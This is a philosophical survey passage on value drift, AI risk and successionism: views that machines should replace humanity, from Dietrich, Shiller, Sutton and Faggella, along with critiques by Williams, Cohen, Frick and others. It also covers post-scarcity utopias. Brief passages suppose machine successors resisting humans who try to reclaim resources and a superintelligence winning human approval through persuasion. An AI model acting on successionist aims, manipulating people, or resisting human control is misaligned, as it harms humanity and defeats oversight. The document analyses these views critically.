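The argument as summarised applies to human descendants changed by culture and selection as much as to machines, so anyone who accepts it should expect our great-great-grandchildren to be joyless killers. Hanson took this as a sign that the argument proves too much. He doubted that joy is rare, that past training tells us nothing about later wants, and that all influence over a mind has to come early. People might spend a long period watching machines and rewarding the behaviour they liked.

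Some people answered that machines would change faster than humans or could want a wider range of things. Hanson replied that culture already changes human desires quickly and makes people very pliable. But people raised in very different cultures still have similar brains, and nearly all feel pain and love their children. A machine may have none of these traits unless its makers manage to build them in.

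Two commenters on Hanson's post disagreed about how predictable wants are. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because any creature with limited abilities will rely on rough signs of success, such as sweetness, and new products will provide those signs. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted chess, poetry or monasticism that way. Both may be right, since an engineer might know that a trained machine will develop some odd tastes without knowing which ones, though the specific tastes matter for safety.

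Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's posts, *Our Past*, includes Hanson's own history of values. In his account, foragers lived in small, fairly equal bands that shared food and disliked anyone who gave orders. Farming required people to work harder, obey superiors and respect property. Most of this felt unnatural, and he thinks fear of ostracism and angry gods made it possible. As industry made people rich, the fear weakened and they drifted back towards forager attitudes to sex, war and authority. They kept the discipline of farming at school and at work, where it creates the wealth.

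He expected the drift to continue only for a while. If our descendants keep competing, their values will come to suit their circumstances rather than ours. He predicted that the next great change would be an economy of emulated human brains, and suggested that religious emulations might more readily accept deletion when a better version of themselves became available.

Those emulations would be very well adapted to their conditions, which is what Bostrom feared, so a reader can understand Hanson correctly and still find them horrifying. Hanson is calmer partly because he thinks people overrate their own values. The game designer Frank Lantz made *Universal Paperclips*, an online game in which the player is the paperclip machine. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he describes Hanson as trying to treat the fear of AI as part of a wider fear of the future and of changing values.

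Foragers would probably have hated farm life, and medieval farmers would have found modern cities godless, yet most people alive today are glad that values changed. Their approval is weak evidence that the changes were good. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson says that changes in values usually follow a fight between factions, whose winners then tell everyone why the result was good. Similarly, our disapproval of our descendants would be weak evidence against them. But no earlier change removed consciousness or the capacity for joy, so the history of foragers and farmers can't show that people would come to accept losing them.

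Hanson did not expect present conditions to last. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes his description of our age as a "dream time", in which people are rich enough to spend vast sums on medicine and schooling that bring no benefit at the margin. He later began to worry about what he calls cultural drift. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan interviewed him about the idea that humanity has broken the process that made it successful. When the world had thousands of small societies, those with harmful customs shrank or copied their neighbours. Now a few enormous cultures share most of their values, so a harmful custom can spread almost everywhere before anything eliminates it. His main example is falling birth rates.

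Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate human values, while Hanson fears that too little competition will let them drift until they become ruinous. A singleton would address Bostrom's fear by limiting competition, but that would also increase the danger Hanson describes.

### Alexander's polluted lake

"Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, is the best-known expression of the fear of competition. Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations in which everyone gives up something they value to compete, but nobody ends up ahead.

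One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers the earnings of every farm by $1. With no filters, the waste from all thousand farms wipes out the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each earns $700.

Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. Each of the others can gain $299 in the same way, whatever the rest do, so an owner who thinks only of his own profit will switch off his filter. Eventually they all earn nothing. None of them wanted a dirty lake, and better technology does not help because the filters already work perfectly.

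Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and deliberate coordination had so far kept such competition from destroying everything people value. For example, an employer cannot make people work all night for long, because they need sleep. Technology tends to remove such limits, and Bostrom's uploads might not need sleep. Alexander put his hope in a superintelligent "Gardener" that would share human values and restrain competition everywhere, but it would be a singleton and have all the dangers of one.

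The lake owners could manage with much less. If 301 of them signed a binding contract to run their filters, each would pay $300 and avoid $301 of damage, even if the other 699 never joined. A modest fine would also work, as long as someone could check the filters. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing villages and irrigation districts that had run shared resources by rules of this kind for generations. They succeeded partly because the members knew one another and could see who was cheating. Countries building weapons in secret cannot check on one another nearly as easily. The untaxed group in the selection model is even harder to deal with, because its share keeps growing no matter how many others cooperate.

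### Carlsmith on mistrust and control

Yudkowsky's two essays make arguments, but they also express a general attitude that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called "deep atheism" in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). Like any atheist, a deep atheist doesn't believe that a good God made the world, but also looks for other things that people trust for no better reason and stops trusting those too.

Carlsmith begins with nature, recalling the wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive and the old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. (He also checked one of Yudkowsky's examples, beetles that supposedly became cannibals when a biologist selected them for small populations, and did not find the result in the paper Yudkowsky had cited.) If no good mind made the world, there is no reason to expect that whatever exists will be good. He compares this to shaking a box of sand. Someone who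 values only sandcastles should expect to be disappointed, though the sand will be blank rather than bad. But most arrangements of sand don't suffer, so someone who wants only an absence of suffering should expect to get it.

The mistrust extends to intelligence. Intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but Yudkowsky thinks it does not determine what the mind wants. A very intelligent machine that wanted to make paperclips would be better at making them. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a clever enough mind would discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical ones. Carlsmith answers that if reason could lead any mind to be good, we should expect aliens and machines to end up sharing our morality. But if they could learn what is good through reason and still not care, the moral truths would offer little protection.

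Carlsmith shares much of this outlook, but he doesn't think it justifies constant vigilance. Checking everything yourself takes time and attention, and is worthwhile only if danger is likely enough and you are better at finding it than the people you decline to trust. A person who examines the evidence may find that her parents are sensible and her bank is sound. Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky sometimes treats the loss of such trust as a mark of rationality, when it is a conclusion about particular parents and institutions. He also remarks that people can come to have nobody above them by deciding that everyone else is a child.

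In later essays of the same series, Carlsmith warned that the mistrust can extend from machines to other people. If a future with slightly wrong values is worthless, other people are also a danger, because their values differ slightly from one's own and might differ more after centuries of reflection and growing power. Someone who fully accepts this reasoning will want only her own values to shape the future. If her rivals reasoned the same way, they would all have grounds to fight over control, even if they were decent people who wanted much the same things. He thought that respect for boundaries, tolerance and a spread of power should restrain this urge, and that people should be willing to leave some of the future to others.

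His warning doesn't show that the mistrust is mistaken. If a slightly wrong value would ruin everything, sharing power would do great harm. But a person may be wrong about her own values, which is a reason to share power, because taking sole control also removes everyone who could correct her.

### Whether anyone can mistrust nature

One can object that mistrust, like trust, treats nature as a person. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on a thing. A friend who breaks a promise betrays me because I depended on her goodwill, but I only rely on a shelf, so its collapse is not a betrayal. Nature has no goodwill either, so it can neither keep faith with people nor betray them. Yet Carlsmith describes nature as a person, calling it "a terrible Mother" with a blank stare, who eats her own babies, although he argues that nobody is there.

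A deep atheist can reply that the language is only a figure of speech. She means that people should not expect a good outcome without evidence, which is true because nature is not a person. The reply succeeds, but it removes part of the emotional case for control. A child with a murderous mother has reason to fear everything she does, but people have no such general reason to fear indifferent processes, some of which are far more reliable than others. The Sun has risen on schedule for billions of years, while influenza viruses change every winter. Nature also produced human kindness and the judgement of anyone who proposes to take charge.

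People can ask how often a particular natural process fails and what it would cost to guard against the failure, instead of asking whether nature deserves trust. An engineer who learns that a river floods its valley one year in twenty has good reason to build a dyke there, but the flooding doesn't justify damming every river in the country.

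## Machine successors and the value of the human species, 2006 to 2026

Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared successors that would lack joy, variety or consciousness. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that if the successors had more of all three than people have, and treated one another better, nobody would need to regret the end of humanity. Some of them think people ought to bring it about. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity.

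### Dietrich's kinder machines

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, proposed replacing humans with machines in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007). He complained that people are wiping out other species and are cruel to one another, and he traced some of the worst cruelty to evolution. He reported that the best predictor of whether someone will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather. Among langur monkeys, a new dominant male kills the infants that his predecessor fathered, and Dietrich thought humans had inherited similar tendencies. He doubted that education could remove them. But he thought engineers could build "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with humanity's art, science and best moral theories but none of its inherited malice, and that humans should then die out.

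An inherited tendency does not fix how people behave. The great majority of stepfathers never harm a child, and historians estimate that the murder rate in western Europe fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Dietrich's argument depends on the worst human behaviour being incurable, but this history suggests that much of it can be cured.

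Dietrich gave more attention to the objection that his machines would be dull. They would receive science ready-made and would never have worshipped the Sun or feared thunder as the work of a god, so they might feel no awe and create no art. He replied that they would inherit the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists, and that these would be enough to fill them with wonder. Perhaps they would, but a mind can puzzle over consciousness without wanting to make art.

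### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), wanted to replace people because artificial successors could have much better lives, whereas Dietrich's reason was that people behave badly. Shiller's argument has four premises.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
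2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

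He concluded that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He ruled out force and suicide, and suggested that each generation could be smaller than the last, with the final humans having their artificial descendants for company. He left open whether anyone would have a duty to take part, and accepted that people may have a right to bear children. He claimed only that replacement would be the decent thing for the species to do.

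Shiller bases his argument for the third premise on a problem that Parfit made famous. A policy on energy or transport affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If people decide to go on warming the planet, those who later suffer from the heat may exist only because of that decision, in which case it has not made them worse off. Most people still think the decision is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. He argues that anyone who accepts this has no good reason not to choose a better future when one is available.

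But many people treat misery and happiness differently. They think it wrong to have a child whose life would be torment, but see nothing wrong in not having a child who would be happy. Shiller replies that nearly every policy does some harm in the far future, so an absolute ban on causing harm, whatever the benefits, would forbid almost everything. This argument defeats an absolute ban, but not the milder view that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. That view would weaken the case for creating blissful machines without forbidding ordinary policies.

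He also compares his proposal with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. That principle applies to couples who have already decided to have a child. Concluding that they should prefer a machine to any child requires a further argument.

Shiller and Dietrich disagree about the rest of nature. Dietrich's machines would leave other living things in peace. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about equally plausible that people should remove all animal life from the Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could make better use of the space.

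### If the successors feel nothing

Shiller acknowledges that he cannot properly defend his assumption about consciousness. He sketches an argument that if engineers can copy what neurons do, they should be able to build creatures that act as people do. People already attribute experiences to animals because animals behave in similar ways to people, as a result of similar processes. This reasoning gives some support to the view that a close copy of a brain would be conscious, but much less to the view that a machine would be if it works differently and has learned to sound like a person from human writing, since its training already explains the resemblance.

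According to hedonists, a world of brilliant machines that felt nothing would contain no well-being. Desire theorists would have to decide whether a system without feelings can have the kind of desires that matter for well-being. Those who count knowledge and achievement as goods might find plenty of both in such a world, but they would still have to say whom these were good for.

The value of machine successors depends heavily on whether they are conscious. Suppose the Earth's resources can support human lives worth 100 units of well-being in total, and that the same resources could instead support machine lives worth 1,000 units if the machines are conscious and zero if they are not.

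| Use of resources | Machines are conscious | Machines are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| All for humans | 100 | 100 |
| All for machines | 1,000 | 0 |
| 99% for machines, 1% for humans | 991 | 1 |

If these are the only considerations, replacing everyone has a higher expected value than keeping everyone once the chance of machine consciousness exceeds one in ten. But if the machines are conscious, leaving a hundredth of the resources to humans reduces the total by less than 1 per cent. If they are not, the remaining humans might discover the mistake, take back the other resources and restore the total to about 100. In that case, keeping some humans would be the better choice unless the chance of consciousness were above about 92 per cent. So even a person who cares only about total well-being has little reason to want every human replaced. This assumes that people with a hundredth of the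 world's resources could recover the rest, which would be difficult if the machines resisted.

People could also make the opposite mistake and treat conscious machines as mere tools. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that sufficiently sophisticated artificial beings could deserve as much moral consideration as humans, and that being created by people would not lower their moral standing. People would then have duties towards such beings, but these duties would not require humans to die out, just as parents' duties to their children do not require them to stop having more.

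### From forecast to approval

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in March 2025. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as arguing that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence".

Sutton's first statement is a forecast and his second is a moral judgement. Replacement is *inevitable* if it will happen whatever people do, *permissible* if those who bring it about do nothing wrong, and *good* if it makes the world better.

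In the very long run the forecast is probably right. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, published a page predicting that no creature alive when the Sun dies, about six billion years from now, will be human. The page adds that people who expect machines to surpass human abilities disagree mainly about how soon. But the certainty that something will happen eventually is no reason to do it now. Murder is wrong even though everyone dies. Nobody has a duty to prevent what nobody can prevent. Still, a doctor who cannot save a dying patient may not poison her, and her death is not good just because it is certain.

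A permissible choice may not be a good one. A couple may decide to have no children, for example, without thinking that this will make the world better. It may also be impermissible to bring about a good outcome by force. A government that forced people to accept a better future might wrong them, which is why Shiller ruled out force.

Sutton also defends succession by comparing machines to children. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* identifies the essay's author as David A. Price. When Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with machines wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

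Most parents would refuse the button. But they give up control of a child gradually, after watching how he behaves, and they would object strongly if he grew up and decided to kill them. Their objection would have nothing to do with DNA, because a person has a right to go on living even if she thinks her genes are ordinary.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a condition that Sutton's remarks leave out. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a WIRED article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

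That September he held another at the New York Academy of Sciences, by invitation only. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published in May 2026, reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026), a Greek summary of the article, adds that the guests included people connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The gathering shows that the view has followers near the leading laboratories, but not how many, since Faggella chose whom to invite and some guests, like Carson, came to object.

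Faggella's test concerns who decides the future, not who lives in it, so a worthy successor might choose to keep humans alive and well. The test also relies on human approval, which a machine much cleverer than people might win by persuasion without deserving it. Supporters also disagree about what a successor should be worthy of. Some want to maximise an abstract quantity such as complexity or intelligence. A reader commenting on the essay *Alignment and succession* distinguishes this from preferring particular minds for their compassion or their poetry, and warns that anyone whose formula scores a uniform cloud of gas highest should distrust the formula.

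In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that these ideas spread because they relieve a painful conflict felt by people who build AI while fearing that it may end humanity. The ideas give them a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history. This may well explain why some of them find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Opponents of successionism can have motives too. A novelist, for example, may fear that machines will write better novels.

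### Williams's benevolent aliens

Successionists ask what would be best for the world as a whole. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people were free to reject that framing. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death, he agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but added that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. People are important to one another, and he thought they could care about human beings as such without claiming that humanity matters to the universe.

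Williams imagined that benevolent, fair and far-sighted aliens who know human history well come to manage the Earth. They conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe would be better off if they removed humanity. A person committed to impartial morality might find their reasoning sound and feel obliged to help them. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" was the only question left to ask such a person.

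Savulescu replied in a 2009 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" that loyalty to a species resembles racism and sexism. He argued that all three treat membership of a biological group as important in itself, when what should matter is a being's capacities, such as the ability to reason and act for reasons.

Williams had foreseen the comparison with racism. He pointed out that racists seldom give skin colour alone as their reason. They claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and these claims are false. "She is a human being", by contrast, works as a reason for helping someone without any such claims. But a racist who gave up his false beliefs and said only that he preferred his own kind would be more honest and no less racist, so a loyalty can't be excused merely because it doesn't rest on false claims.

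Loyalty to one's own kind permits some acts but not others. A mother may spend her savings on her own child when a stranger's child needs the money more, but she may not kill the stranger's child to obtain a kidney. Racists have appealed to loyalty to justify enslaving people and denying them votes. Williams's humans want only to stay alive on their own planet, which is much easier to defend and requires no appeal to loyalty. A peaceful alien who had settled in Leeds would have the same right to resist removal, and her human neighbours would have good reason to hide her.

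The thought experiment therefore gets much of its force from the threat to living people. A version that tested loyalty alone would have the aliens offer everyone a long and pleasant life in return for having no children, and everyone freely accept. Nobody's rights would suffer, yet many readers would still feel that something had gone wrong. Welsh speakers' wish that their grandchildren should speak Welsh is then a closer comparison than race. They can wish this without believing that Welsh is better than English or thinking less of English speakers. The wish is innocent and gives them a reason to act, but it gives much less reason to someone who has never cared about Welsh.

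Williams comes close to defending the biological species, because he would side with humans even against aliens who surpassed them in every human capacity. But his argument leaves unclear who counts as human. A woman whose grandchildren carried edited genes would presumably still consider them on her side, even if a biologist classified them as another species.

### Reasons to keep what already exists

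G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, defended a kind of conservatism that does not depend on loyalty to a group. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. If a machine could turn a fine old painting into a slightly finer new one, using the same canvas and pigment, a curator who agreed to this would care only about how much value the painting held. Cohen thought that valuing the painting meant wanting that particular painting to survive. He distinguished this from the attachment a person may have to something because it is hers, such as a worn-out chair that nobody else would keep.

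In his fourth premise, Shiller treats humanity as a container for well-being, since he compares creatures only by how much well-being they would produce from the planet's resources. Cohen's argument for keeping what exists explains what many people find offensive about that. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep what exists, so his argument leaves open how much better the replacement would have to be. He also refused to protect injustice just because it already existed.

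The argument can justify protecting any existing species, capacity or way of life that is valuable. Ways of life are the hardest to protect because they change all the time. Applied strictly, the argument would imply that foragers should not have taken up farming. It would also stop favouring humans once a flourishing machine civilisation existed, because people would then have the same reason not to destroy that civilisation.

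A related dispute concerns whether individuals can be replaced. Peter Singer has argued that killing an animal with no awareness of itself can in principle be compensated for by creating another, but that persons cannot be replaced in this way. He defended the second claim partly by treating each new desire as a debit that satisfying it only cancels. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, considers this "debit view" untenable. If it were right, it would be a problem for Shiller, since even the most contented machine, like any human child, could at best cancel the debits its desires created.

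Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argued that humanity has *final* value, meaning value for its own sake. He based this on what humans can do, including speaking, reasoning, acting morally, and making and understanding art and science. Valuing humanity this way gives us reason to ensure its survival, but not to produce as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants it to survive but need not want everyone to speak it. Frick can therefore regret extinction without supposing that people who never exist have missed anything.

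Frick argues for protecting humanity because of its capacities, but machines might have those capacities too. If what matters is that some creatures reason and make music, a machine civilisation could carry on that value. Machines could not replace humanity if it is valuable as a particular thing with its own history, just as an exact copy of Venice in the Nevada desert could not replace Venice. Frick needs something like Cohen's argument to get from valuing the capacities to valuing humanity in particular.

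### Projects that need a future

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, asked what people would lose in their own lifetimes if they knew that humanity would soon end. He imagined someone learning that she will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He also considered a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but people can no longer have children. He thought that in both cases many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher, for example, would see little point in working on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop. He suggested that even reading and enjoying music might come to seem less worthwhile. He concluded that people depend on the survival of strangers more than they realise.

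This bears on Shiller's condition that replacement should do little harm to present people. If the last generations lost confidence in most of their activities, the harm would be great. Shiller expects the artificial descendants to prevent that loss. Danaher supports him in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after one's own death, helps to make life meaningful, and that artificial offspring could provide it.

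Whether machine successors could carry on human projects depends on the project. A mathematician might be delighted to leave her unfinished proof to machines, but a cancer researcher would have nobody left to treat. A man who has spent thirty years keeping up a village's Easter procession wants people who know what it commemorates to walk in it. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to want successors that can take over the things they care about. In many cases those successors will need human capacities, in some they will have to share a way of life, and in a few they will need human bodies.

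The argument also rests on a guess about how people would feel. People already know that the Earth will become uninhabitable one day, and few worry about it. If the decline took several centuries, each generation would grow up expecting it and, by Agar's reasoning, might accept it as normal. Scheffler could then say little against replacement on their behalf, but Cohen and Frick could still object that something valuable was ending.

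### Kirsch, Rubin and Ćirković

Commonweal (2023) asked four writers what, if anything, about humans is irreplaceable, prompted by *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a short book by the American critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch argues that two movements with opposite aims both expect a world without people. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay he adapted from the book, pictures humanity on a crumbling mountain ledge. Antihumanists, who think people are too destructive to deserve their place on Earth, expect humanity to fall and would not call it a tragedy if no one survived. Transhumanists expect people to climb, and *Homo sapiens* to disappear in the process. Kirsch quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that he loves humanity "because of our capacity to flourish" and not because its members are *Homo sapiens*. In *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually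 Means to Be "Human"*, Sarah Bakewell, a historian of humanism, similarly calls the two movements opposites that meet at the extremes.

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, had made a more detailed case in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), directed at Moravec, Kurzweil and others whom he called "extinctionists". Rubin asked who "we" were in Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software". He argued that a machine with a perfect memory, different senses and far faster thoughts would have as little in common with the person it came from as an adult has with the baby in an old photograph, so the promised benefits would go to somebody else. He added that nobody can judge whether the machines' world would be better. A lemur in a modern city would be terrified and could not have imagined what makes a human life good, and people are probably closer to lemurs than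 the machines would be to people.

The first objection counts against anyone who promises readers immortality, but not against Shiller, who never claims that the machines would be us. The second does count against him, because he has to know that the artificial lives would be better. It also limits Rubin, because someone who cannot understand the machines' lives cannot say that they would be worse. There is still a reason for caution, since a person who does not know whether an irreversible exchange is a good one should hesitate to make it.

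Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, answers both critics in *The penalty of Adams*. He uses the name "Rubin's fallacy" for a 2006 sentence in which Rubin accuses the party of post-humanity of giving up on mankind. Ćirković points out that new forms of life need not end older ones. Bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He says that most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humans neither necessary nor desirable, although he cites no survey. Kirsch's charge is fair to Dietrich and Shiller, who openly call for human extinction, but not to Bostrom, who wanted enhancement to be a choice.

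Ćirković also claims that Kirsch's defence of humanity as it is cannot last. He argues that evolution will continue whatever people decide, and that a free society that refuses to change human nature may not survive a fanatic with modern weapons. He concludes that the only real alternatives are antihumanism and transhumanism. But he defines transhumanism as any thought or action that assumes people can improve the human condition by using knowledge to solve problems. That definition includes a government that vaccinates children and, very probably, Kirsch himself.

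Ćirković's examples from biology prove that replacement is not inevitable, which is a good answer to Sutton. They are weaker evidence of how likely it is, because he chose cases in which the older forms survived. Several other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago. All of them are now extinct, though some of their genes survive in people living today. Researchers still dispute how much our own species contributed to their extinction.

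Survival can also mean very little. When oxygen built up in the atmosphere, microbes that it poisons survived, but they now live mostly in places such as deep mud and animal guts. If people survived in similarly confined places, they might still reason and make music, but they would have no say in what happened to the rest of the planet.

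## Utopias in which technology succeeds, 2019 to 2026

Machines that surpassed people might cure every disease, do all the work and grant nearly every wish, rather than push people into some corner of the planet. Several philosophers have assumed that technology will succeed to this extent and asked what would then make a life good. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, argues that such worlds are worth imagining even if they never exist, because theories of justice usually take scarcity, death and limited altruism for granted. Imagining a world without these conditions shows how much a theory depends on them. The same method can test theories of well-being.

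### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the best-known test of hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences from a catalogue, two years at a time, and while in the tank she believes they are real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse the tank. He thought people want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality nobody has made for them. If the tank offers more pleasure than ordinary life and people are right to refuse it, hedonism is false.

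*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Nozick with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who held that accurate knowledge is worth having only if it increases welfare.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent stayed, as did half of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If contact with reality had mattered most to them, nearly all of the last group should have left. Many students seem to have preferred whichever life they already had.

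Dan Weijers found the same attachment to the familiar in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). Of the students he asked, 84 per cent refused Nozick's original offer, but some gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, answers split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with two pills in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018). About three in ten people would enter the machine, about half would take a pill with similar effects, and a large majority would take a pill that made them function better in the real world.

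These results weaken Nozick's argument, since people may refuse the machine because they dislike tanks or are attached to their present lives. But hedonists still face a difficulty, because about half the people Hindriks and Douven asked turned down even the pill, and hedonists have to say that all of them were mistaken about their own good.

### Danaher's life of games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of work. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them, because jobs take up much of their lives, put them in an employer's power and often pay unfairly. But machines that can do people's jobs can also do much of what people hoped to do instead. He worries most that machines will cut the connection between human effort and what happens in the world.

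Suppose a chemist spends ten years developing a malaria drug. It is her achievement because her skill and effort produced it, and a great one because the task was hard and the result matters. If a machine can find a better drug in an afternoon, her ten years of work will help no patients, and if she asks the machine for the drug instead, the achievement won't be hers. Anyone who counts achievement as an objective good must accept that she has lost something, although the patients who would have died during those ten years have gained far more.

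Danaher considers two responses. The first is for people to merge with machines, so that they can keep up and human effort still matters. He sees the appeal, since people have always extended themselves with tools. But he expects this "cyborg" utopia to preserve the competitive working life that automation should end, because once some workers have implants, others will need them to get a job. People with implants would also depend on whoever supplied the parts, and most of the technology does not exist.

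Danaher prefers a "virtual" utopia. An activity can be virtual in his sense if people know that its stakes are trivial or invented, so chess counts even without a headset. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make the task harder because she wants to play golf. Games keep the skill, effort and friendship of work even when nothing important depends on the result. Danaher also takes up Nozick's proposal for a society in which people form communities of their own design and leave them when they like. This would be much easier if each group could build a virtual world.

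The players differ from Nozick's person in the tank because they know they are playing and make their own moves, often against real opponents. Chess offers some evidence for Danaher. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still play chess and admire the human champion. But today's players can also do things that matter to other people. Suits himself imagined that people with nothing but games might feel that their lives were worthless. Danaher's league would also have to exclude players with implants, as chess organisers exclude computers, so his two utopias could not be freely combined.

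### Bostrom's deep utopia

Danaher's players don't need to work, while the people Bostrom considers in *Deep Utopia* (2024) don't need to do anything. He assumes that technology has nearly reached its limits and that society is peaceful and well governed.

He calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy*. A retired woman with a good pension already lives without a job, and she still has practical reasons to exercise, study Italian, choose curtains and look after her grandchildren. *Deep redundancy* removes these reasons too. A pill keeps her fit and a device gives her fluent Italian. Software picks curtains she likes better than any she would have picked, and a robot is more patient with the children than she is. She can still do all these things herself, but doing so no longer produces a better result.

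Bostrom arranges his answers like rings of defence, so that a reader who finds one inadequate can add the next.

1. Pleasure. Engineers could make people feel far better than anyone does now, all the time.
2. The content of experience. People could take their pleasure in beauty, understanding or love, and not in a blank glow.
3. Activity for its own sake. They could dance or explore instead of only absorbing experiences.
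4. Artificial purpose. They could adopt goals that require their own effort, as players do, and even alter their brains so that they cared deeply about them.
5. Ties to other people and to the past. A man may want to keep a promise, take part in a festival or honour his dead parents, and he can't hand these over to a machine if the point is that he should do them.

The first ring alone would produce a population much like the citizens of *Brave New World*. The second and third add what Huxley's citizens lack, but they still leave people with nothing they need to do. The fifth is the best answer to deep redundancy, because it gives people reasons to act that better machines cannot remove. For example, a daughter has a reason to tend her mother's grave herself even if a robot would do it more neatly.

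These reasons depend on what people still want, and Bostrom's utopians can change that too. A mother who longs for her son to visit could have the longing removed, which would give him one less reason to come. To keep purposes of this kind, people would have to leave some of their desires unchanged.

### Whether satisfied wishes amount to happiness

The Polish philosopher Agnieszka Lekka-Kowalik (2022), in *Transhumanistyczne szczęście*, argues that people who get everything they wish for may still not be happy. Writing before *Deep Utopia* appeared, she criticizes Bostrom's earlier essays and David Pearce, who wants technology to abolish all suffering. She defines happiness as lasting, full and justified satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and argues that a series of satisfied wishes cannot provide it.

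Each satisfaction passes, so a person who lives by her wishes has to keep finding new ones. Satisfaction must also have true grounds. A husband may be content with his marriage only because he does not know that his wife is unfaithful, and will lose that contentment when he finds out. Finally, a goal has to be worth pursuing. Lekka-Kowalik writes that counting the needles on the pines in a city park does not give a life meaning unless something like a sick friend's medicine depends on the right number.

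The first point is a strong objection to wish fulfilment, and evidence that people adapt to many improvements supports it. It is a weaker objection to Pearce, who wants to raise people's mood permanently, not just satisfy one wish after another. The requirement of true grounds does apply to him, because a permanently good mood could last however often a person was betrayed.

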